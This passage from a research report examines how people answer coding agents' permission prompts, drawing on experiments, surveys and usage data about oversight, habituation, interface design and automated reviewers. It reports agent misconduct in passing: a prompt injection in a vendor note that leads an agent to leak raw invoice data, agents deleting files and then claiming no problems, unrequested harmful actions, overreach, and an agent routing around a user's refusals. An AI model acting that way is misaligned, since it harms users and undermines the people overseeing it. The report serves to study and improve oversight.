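A modest improvement in the agent can thus make the combination of agent and reviewer worse. But this reviewer originally missed a fifth of the bad actions, so if the agent proposes fewer than a fifth as many, fewer get through even if the reviewer stops reading. This calculation treats all bad actions as equally harmful. If the remaining ones are the unusual cases Bainbridge worried about, each may do more damage, and the reviewer may be less able to recognize them.

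Reviewers will probably also catch more mistakes when the agent's reliability visibly changes. People caught more gauge failures when the automation had good and bad spells, so a programmer may read more carefully after catching an agent's mistake or switching to an unfamiliar model. After months with an agent that performs steadily, the programmer will probably read less carefully. An agent that occasionally makes obvious, harmless mistakes might even keep its reviewer more alert than one whose rare mistakes are all hard to see.

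Finally, reviewers should catch more problems when they have no competing task. A programmer who answers prompts while writing other code or supervising several agents is much like the participants who had to manage the joystick and the fuel pumps. Someone whose only job was to review would be closer to those who only watched the gauges. The advantage may shrink over a long shift, because watching for rare problems is tiring. Full-time review would also take up the time that many people use an agent to free for other work.

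## How people respond to permission prompts from coding agents

Research on warnings and automation suggests that people who answer an agent's permission prompts will approve many bad actions. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. But usage data and surveys suggest that people are more selective than this figure implies.

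### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It describes them as professional testers in its article and as paid developers in its chart of the results. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects.

Partway through each session, the tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, auto mode, on the same commands.

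| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the testers' 143 catches, the reviewer's 937, and the counts for both kinds of disagreement between tester and reviewer. The other numbers here are calculated from those by subtraction. The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between their rate and the reviewer's 89%.

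Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6, so the commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too. Blocking every command that either the tester or the reviewer rejected would have raised the catch rate only from the reviewer's 89.0% to 89.6%. However, these testers were answering every prompt. The experiment didn't test showing people only the few requests that a model flagged as uncertain, which would give them fewer prompts to read and more reason to read them.

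Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average can hide large differences between people. One tester in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none, or everyone may have read about one prompt in seven. An employer could find careful reviewers and give them the risky work only in the first case. In March, Anthropic called an earlier version of auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict this, since it measured typical testers and not the most careful ones.

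Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Its article doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't judge whether a programmer would find them as obviously dangerous as Anthropic does.

### The decline during a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share that the automated reviewer caught stayed about the same.

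This decline is close to what we would expect from the app-store experiment on habituation. At the rate measured in that experiment, 50 identical-looking prompts would lower a catch rate of 17% to about 5%. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic's "early" prompts were not all first prompts, and some testers in the later group may have seen many more than 50.

The decline accounts for few of the misses, however. If all testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate, they would have caught about 179, only 36 more than they did, or 4% of the 910 dangerous commands they approved. Testers missed 83% of dangerous commands at the start and 95% after 50 prompts, so most of the failure was present from the beginning. A break after every 20 prompts would have helped little unless it also raised the early catch rate.

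The late catch rate may also be based on few people. If no group of testers had a catch rate above 17%, the 5% group can have included at most about 28% of testers, because a larger share would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. That is at most about 300 people and 15 refusals. If the group was much smaller, its true catch rate could be well above or below 5%.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect who reached the later prompts. A tester who approves everything instantly gets through 50 prompts sooner than one who reads them, so the later group may include more people who were careless from the start. Randomly assigning the command to the 5th, 20th or 60th prompt would largely solve this, provided the researchers also counted testers who finished before reaching it.

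The decline is also harder to interpret without knowing how often testers refused harmless prompts. Suppose early testers refused 3% of them, giving a d′ of about 0.9. If later testers also refused 3%, their d′ would be only 0.2, and they would have lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 0.5%, their d′ would still be about 0.9, and they would only have become more willing to approve. An employer might shorten sessions in the first case and, in the second, plant more bad commands so that reviewers expect them.

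### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reported in an August article that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March it had reported 93%, so the share that users refuse fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. If 5 in 1,000 prompts are dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, fewer than one of the 30 prompts they refuse per 1,000 would be dangerous. In the other cases, the user may want the agent to do something else. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern in their reasons for stepping in while an agent works. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in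 the wrong direction (65%). About half stepped in when it changed more than they had asked for, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of all active users with one of these broad rules is about 48% if those percentages refer to all active users, or about 24% if they refer only to users who wrote rules.

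Sixty-two percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. Annoyance is a likely reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of damage by agents and finds that automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them. It argues that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

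The 97% figure excludes commands that users have already allowed through the rules, because those commands no longer produce prompts. The remaining prompts should therefore be somewhat less routine than the agent's actions as a whole, yet users still approve nearly all of them.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently as well as less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier data from Anthropic, in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for a long task that is drifting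 off course, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a shared branch, because the deletion would finish before anyone could interrupt it.

Dangerous approvals also happen on real projects. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Both percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their most sensitive work, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods.

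### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more often. That may be true, but the two figures measure different things.

Users who reject a plan are often asking for a better one. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes most of a plan but wants an extra test may choose this option, perhaps several times before approving the final version. A user has much less to improve in a request to run `npm test`.

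A plan also covers many actions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's actions and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. If the objections are independent, the share of plans with n actions that this user rejects is

1 − 0.97^n.

If a user rejects 3% of single actions, and rejects any plan containing an action they would reject, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 actions, assuming their objections are independent. That is 13 times the rate for single actions. Real plans don't list every command, and objections tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that people could reject plans more often than single actions even if they paid equal attention to both.

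Users may also enter plan mode because they want to review the approach before work starts. Those users are probably more interested in the plan than a programmer is in a prompt that interrupts other work.

Even so, people don't accept everything an agent proposes. Claude Code's plan prompt lists the options for approval before the option to keep planning, but users choose to keep planning about two times in five. They evidently push back when they have something to judge and disagreeing gets them a better result.

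### When practitioners look closely

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Some said they check only one part of the request, most often the file name (31.8%).

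How carefully they review a request depends heavily on the action requested. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look more closely at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, while 56.1% would never grant administrator access. 67.3% are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. A programmer with these habits who asked for a local cleanup might well question a request to delete shared branches.

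These self-reports are hard to reconcile with the results for planted commands. In the same survey, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The two groups may differ, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions probably care about them more than most. People can also overestimate how careful they are, because they can't remember dangerous requests they never noticed.

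Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve each of seven types of agent action without close review. For each type, between 21% and 36% answered "often" or "very often". The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and highest for using the internet and connected tools. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type this way. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the others, so careful code review apparently doesn't make developers much more careful about approving actions. With 203 respondents, the gap could easily be chance.

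Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that telling programmers about more accidents is unlikely to be enough to make them review more closely.

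In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines instead of a stable preference. This is a problem for permission systems that learn from a user's past answers. A programmer might approve 20 branch deletions on the evening before a release but question several of them on a quiet morning. A system that treats those approvals as a stable preference will stop asking about deletions from then on. A "Don't ask again" option can cause the same problem, but the programmer at least chooses to create that rule.

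Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. A plain No may mean "don't run this command" or "don't try to do this at all".

### Testing the explanations

Any explanation has to account for the high approval rate in everyday use, the early misses in Anthropic's experiment, and the further decline over a session. The default effect, habituation, complacency and sensible skimming each explain some of this. All four depend on a programmer being able to recognize the danger after reading the command, which needs testing first.

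Programmers may read a command without understanding it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most permission prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and that this kind of prompt gives the user the least information. Even a short command can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

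Another experiment suggests that judging an agent's actions is hard even when bad ones are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, people explicitly approved most of the overreach. Rarity can't explain these approvals, and people had little time to become habituated over 18 actions. But overreach depends on what the user wanted, so it is harder to recognize than a command that would be dangerous in almost any project.

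A control group would show how much of Anthropic's result comes from poor understanding. The researchers could show similar programmers the same commands, mixed with harmless ones, and ask which are dangerous. If the programmers identified 90% of the dangerous commands, most testers must have failed to look. If they identified only 40%, better attention alone could not have raised the catch rate much above 40%.

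The default effect probably contributes, because approving is often the easiest thing to do. Users can even approve by accident. In a bug report about the code editor Cursor, *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, a user pressed Enter to search a chat just as an approval dialog appeared, and the keypress approved the request. In another thread on the same forum, *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests*, someone replied that Enter should now approve requests to use outside tools, as it already does for terminal commands.

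But saying yes is just as easy after 50 prompts as it is at the start, so this explanation can't account for the decline. In the antivirus experiment described earlier, swapping the order of two buttons changed about 15% of answers. A shift of that size would still have left Anthropic's testers approving about two thirds of the dangerous commands early in a session. To measure the effect, researchers could list No first for half the testers and plant both harmless and dangerous commands. If order were the main problem, the testers who saw No first should refuse more commands of both kinds.

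**Habituation** fits the decline well. It can also explain the early misses, but only if testers arrived with habits from other software, which is plausible because the experiment with score boxes showed that habituation spreads to similar-looking dialogs. Anthropic doesn't report how much its testers had used coding agents before.

There is also evidence that reviewers approve more of agents' work over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes to a project) from AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people didn't rise over the same period. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely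 cause. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

Comments are a poor measure of inspection, which weakens that argument. A reviewer who reads just as carefully will find fewer faults in better code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out real improvement. A better test for permission prompts would compare daily users of coding agents with programmers who have never used one. If the newcomers missed just as many dangerous commands in their first few prompts, habits from earlier agent use would not explain the early misses. Changing the look of some planted prompts would show whether people notice the danger when the format is unfamiliar.

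Complacency can explain both the early misses and the decline. Testers had coding work to do, and they may have trusted the agent from the start. Each harmless request would then have given them another reason to trust it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

Since habituation also predicts a decline, researchers would have to vary something other than the number of prompts to distinguish it from complacency. They could keep the prompts identical but have the agent make an obvious, harmless mistake shortly before the planted command in half the sessions. Participants in early interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that failures could get them to actively evaluate the AI's work again. Seeing the mistake should therefore help testers catch more dangerous commands if complacency is the problem, but should help less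 if they have mainly stopped noticing a familiar prompt. A second comparison, with testers who have no coding task, would show how much competing work contributes.

**Sensible skimming** best explains the 97% approval rate, because most commands are harmless and people say they adjust their attention to the risk. It would not normally lead someone to approve a clearly dangerous command. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment had almost nothing to lose, because they were working on somebody else's machine on a project that didn't matter to them. By the earlier formula for when reading is worth the time, a tester who expects no loss has no reason to read. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they are more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The catch rate on real projects may therefore be higher than 13.6%.

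Real stakes don't guarantee careful reading, though. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Some of them may rely on other safeguards, such as tests or restricted access, but the result makes it doubtful that testers would have caught most of the commands on a project that mattered.

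Paying testers a bonus for catching dangerous commands would help distinguish sensible skimming from the other explanations. Suppose a tester earns $30 an hour, knows that 1 prompt in 50 is dangerous, and can raise the chance of catching it by 70 percentage points by reading for 20 seconds. Reading costs about 17 cents of the tester's time per prompt, so it is worthwhile if the bonus for each catch exceeds about $12. Testers who were skimming sensibly should catch far more commands with a $50 bonus than with none. If most testers still approved the dangerous command with the $50 bonus, and the control group had shown that testers could recognize it, habituation or complacency would be the more likely cause.

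## What the approver is shown, and when

A bonus can get a tester to read a permission prompt, but that helps only if the prompt contains what the tester needs to know. An attentive programmer may still approve a bad action if the prompt shows a command but not its effects, or if the action is harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. Designers have tried adding information, asking for approval at better times and making people think before they answer. Each measure has to be judged by how it affects approval of good actions as well as bad ones.

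### Careful checks that miss the problem

Inattention explains few of the errors in *Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each person had the agent write six short Python functions, two of which contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. In 65 of the 71 usable cases, participants did some checking beyond those tests, but they fixed the defect in only 28.

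Many of the checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another 5, they tested a plausible but unrelated risk. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

One function was supposed to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or trying a sensible test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To catch it, a participant had to think of that test or spot the mistake in the code.

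Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their first results, they fixed 51% of the defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. They didn't check more often, but they chose better things to check. The defects varied greatly in difficulty, and judging finished code differs from judging a command. Still, the main problem was that these participants didn't know what to check, so telling them to check more would not have addressed it.

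### Prompts that leave out the effects

A permission prompt can omit the information the approver needs. Uninformative prompts contributed to the file damage in 31 of the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. One user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it for the result. One of the options was to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place, so the user could have approved future edits with that command as well as the one they requested.

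Short commands can hide even more. `cargo build` is the usual way to compile a program written in Rust, but it also runs scripts supplied by the packages the program depends on. A malicious package could use its script to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and the approval prompt would show only `cargo build`. The agent may have no more information than the user does. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately displayed a message that no problems had occurred.

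These reports come from bug trackers, forums and similar places, so we can infer little from 31 in 290 about how often ordinary prompts mislead people. Also, users who had switched off the prompts couldn't have been misled by them.

The paper's remedy is a file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent work on a staged version of the user's files. Afterward, the user reviews a list of files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file instead of the command.

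In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the staging area, where a user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. A user still has to spot the bad change among the staged changes, and a file system can't hold back an email or a deletion on somebody else's server.

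### Actions that are harmful only in context

Sometimes a complete description of the next action is not enough for the approver to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and give the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and then asks to send that file to the auditor.

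The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is wrong only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. A programmer who read every word of the approval prompt would have no reason to refuse. The evidence is in the agent's log, but to see the problem the reviewer would have to connect the step that selected the raw rows, the step that wrote the file, and the request to send it.

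To find out what helps, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. For two thirds of the unsafe requests, reviewers had to know about earlier steps to recognize the violation. The d′ column shows how well reviewers distinguished unsafe requests from good ones, calculated from the two approval rates.

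| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Good actions approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

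The last interface quotes the user's restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the log entries that the statement is based on.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing the same facts around their consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the reduction after statistical adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. Reviewers decided about 5 seconds faster with the organized version than with the log. When the violation passed through several intermediate files, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe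 requests with each interface.

Bad actions were much more common in this experiment than in ordinary work, and the volunteers had nothing to do except review. Both differences should have made them more suspicious than a busy programmer would be. That makes the 55% figure for the plain prompt more striking, but it also means that the best interface's catch rate would probably be lower than 76% in daily use. People might stop reading the longer display after fifty harmless requests.

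The earlier formula for when reading is worth the time also applies to the extra 17 seconds per prompt. Suppose the best interface did keep its 31-point advantage in catch rate. If 1 request in 200 were bad, the extra time would be justified only if a bad action did more than about 3 hours' worth of damage. At 1 in 2,000, the threshold would be about 30 hours. A detailed display therefore makes sense for files leaving the company, but not for routine test runs.

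The consequence statement can also be wrong or incomplete if the record behind it is, and the volunteers saw accurate statements. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that traces where a file's contents came from. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. A statement that left out the raw invoice rows could reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have opened the log.

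### Displays that raise false confidence

Displays of what an agent has done carry that risk. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that looks things up on websites, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants found the step-by-step record long and tiresome, and they missed small errors that changed the result. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only half of those participants noticed.

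In the second study, participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include one the agent carried out badly, and a summary of the sequence tends to hide it.

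For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

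This probably happened partly because the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. The interface for the invoice example avoids this fault by using a separate record of the agent's tool calls. With so few participants, the size of the increase in confidence is uncertain, but people who feel surer about a wrong answer have less reason to look again.

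### Choosing the moment to ask

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person is not a meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or see it after the consequential change. If an action can't be reversed, the agent has to request approval before taking it. There is more choice about when to check work that the agent can redo.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people supervise agents and repeatedly saw them check the result, look back for the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it and wait while it redid the rest. Frequent checks take time, but so does repairing an error that has spread through many later steps.

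Their model gives each step a probability of success and assumes that one error spoils everything after it. If the user has verified the work up to step i and next checks at step j, the chance of finding no error is

p(i+1) × p(i+2) × … × p(j).

If the first error is at step m, the user has to inspect steps i+1 to m, and the agent has to repeat steps m to j. The model adds up the expected time for each possible next check, then works backward from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total.

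In the experiment's shopping task, for example, the agent took eight steps and got each right 87.5% of the time, so it would finish without an error only 34% of the time. Repeating a step took 20 seconds. If step 2 went wrong, a user who checked only at the end would wait 140 seconds for the agent to redo steps 2 to 8, while a user who checked after step 4 would wait 60 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 participants and simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The schedule reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks and seven preferred checking at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted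 their work.

The experiment didn't compare the schedule with per-action approval. The model also assumes that a person who checks will recognize an error, but in the researchers' own preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model measures harm only as time spent on repairs, which isn't a sensible measure for a leaked password. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

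Timing also affects how closely people look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, catching an agent's mistake will make a reviewer more careful with the next request but not for the rest of the session.

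### Making people think before they answer

Designs called cognitive forcing functions try to make people use the information they have, rather than giving them more. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people who had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

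When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient anyway rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

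Participants found the forcing designs more complex and gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that best reduced reliance on wrong advice. At the rate of prompts in OpenAI's snapshot, a 30-second wait before each prompt would also add six hours per 10,000 actions. Many users would probably respond by turning the prompts off.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that cognitive forcing only delays the machine's recommendation. The objection applies fairly well to permission prompts, because the agent's command is the only proposal on the screen however long the user waits. Asking users to first write down what they want, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, at least gives them something to compare the command with.

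Later tests cast doubt on whether forcing works reliably. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that seeing the AI's advice before or after making their own decision made little difference to people who had enough time. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker but followed wrong advice more often. People in a hurry may therefore benefit most from deciding first, but they will also be the least willing to do it.

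A timely warning may achieve as much with less effort. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other figures. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-person study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations.

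The study that most closely resembles plan approval is inconclusive. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts, some of which contained errors, for writing tasks. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

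The assumptions group accepted flawed work less often than the what-if group, but neither differed clearly from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds that the assumptions group's feedback was accurate were about 0.45 times the control group's. Because the simple and adjusted comparisons point in opposite directions, the result doesn't justify adding a compulsory question to every plan. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

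### Better judgment or more refusals

The four-interface experiment is the best evidence that a design can improve discrimination (d′), though reviewers also became more inclined to refuse. If they had reached the best interface's 76% catch rate by refusing more often, with no change in d′, they would have refused about 29% of good actions instead of the actual 14%. The increase in d′ alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 65% without more wrongful refusals, and greater caution accounts for the remaining 11 points. The estimated gain in d′ is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.1 even if we treat every decision as independent.

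Forcing designs probably produce a similar mixture with a smaller gain. Buçinca and colleagues' averages imply that when the AI was right, the share of people choosing the correct ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. If each departure from the AI's choice is counted as a refusal, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The warnings about manipulation are harder to judge, because the 18-point drop would mean less if people also became warier of sound recommendations. Listing No first would probably just make people refuse more.

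For the branch deletion, a better prompt would show the request to "clean up old branches", every branch the command would delete, which of them are on the shared server, and who last changed each one and when. If a colleague had worked on one of them yesterday, the programmer could see a reason to refuse. Adding a 30-second delay to the original prompt wouldn't help, because the command it shows doesn't include that information.

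## Replacing prompts with standing rules or an automated reviewer

A prompt that explains an action's consequences takes longer to read, so a busy programmer will have time for it only if most other prompts disappear. Standing rules and automated reviewers can both remove prompts, but an experiment with 113 people found no improvement in their decisions about the prompts that remained. There is stronger evidence that automated reviewers catch more bad actions than a typical user does, although they can misjudge what the user has agreed to.

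### The argument for fewer prompts

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines two systems that supervise the same coding agent. One refers 5 actions a day to a person and the other refers 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second system's reviewer may let through a malicious command that a fresh reviewer would have caught, although Turan suggests that most people would call this system the safer one.

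The argument has four steps:

1. A person's attention is limited, and every prompt uses some of it.
2. Most prompts concern harmless actions.
3. Removing the harmless prompts leaves more attention for the rest.
4. People therefore make better decisions when they see fewer prompts.

The experiments on habituation support the first step. OpenAI's snapshot supports the second, since its automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests it reviewed. It denied 7, and in 4 of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only 3 requests reached the user. The reviewer is a model and may have wrongly approved some of the 713, but most of the requests would be harmless even if it had made dozens of mistakes.

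The third step depends on correctly identifying the harmless prompts, because the person never sees a bad action that is mistaken for a harmless one. It also assumes that people will use the attention they save to check the remaining prompts. They may use it for their own work instead, as participants in the gauge experiment did when the automation seemed to be working well.

The fourth step assumes that people approve bad actions because they aren't paying attention. More attention won't help a programmer who can't tell what a command does, or one who likes what the agent proposes.

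Turan's simulation shows how the argument works when its assumptions hold. It uses 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and gives the reviewer a reliability of

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of prompts answered so far and C is the number the reviewer can answer before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points per prompt until reliability reaches 20%. Referring every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Referring only the riskiest-looking 64% of actions let 42% through.

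Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session.

### One simulated day under three arrangements

Yan's experiment compared per-action approval with standing rules and with an automated reviewer. US adults from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant, which had no access to real accounts, through a day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning. They were paid $10 and took about 11 minutes on average. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

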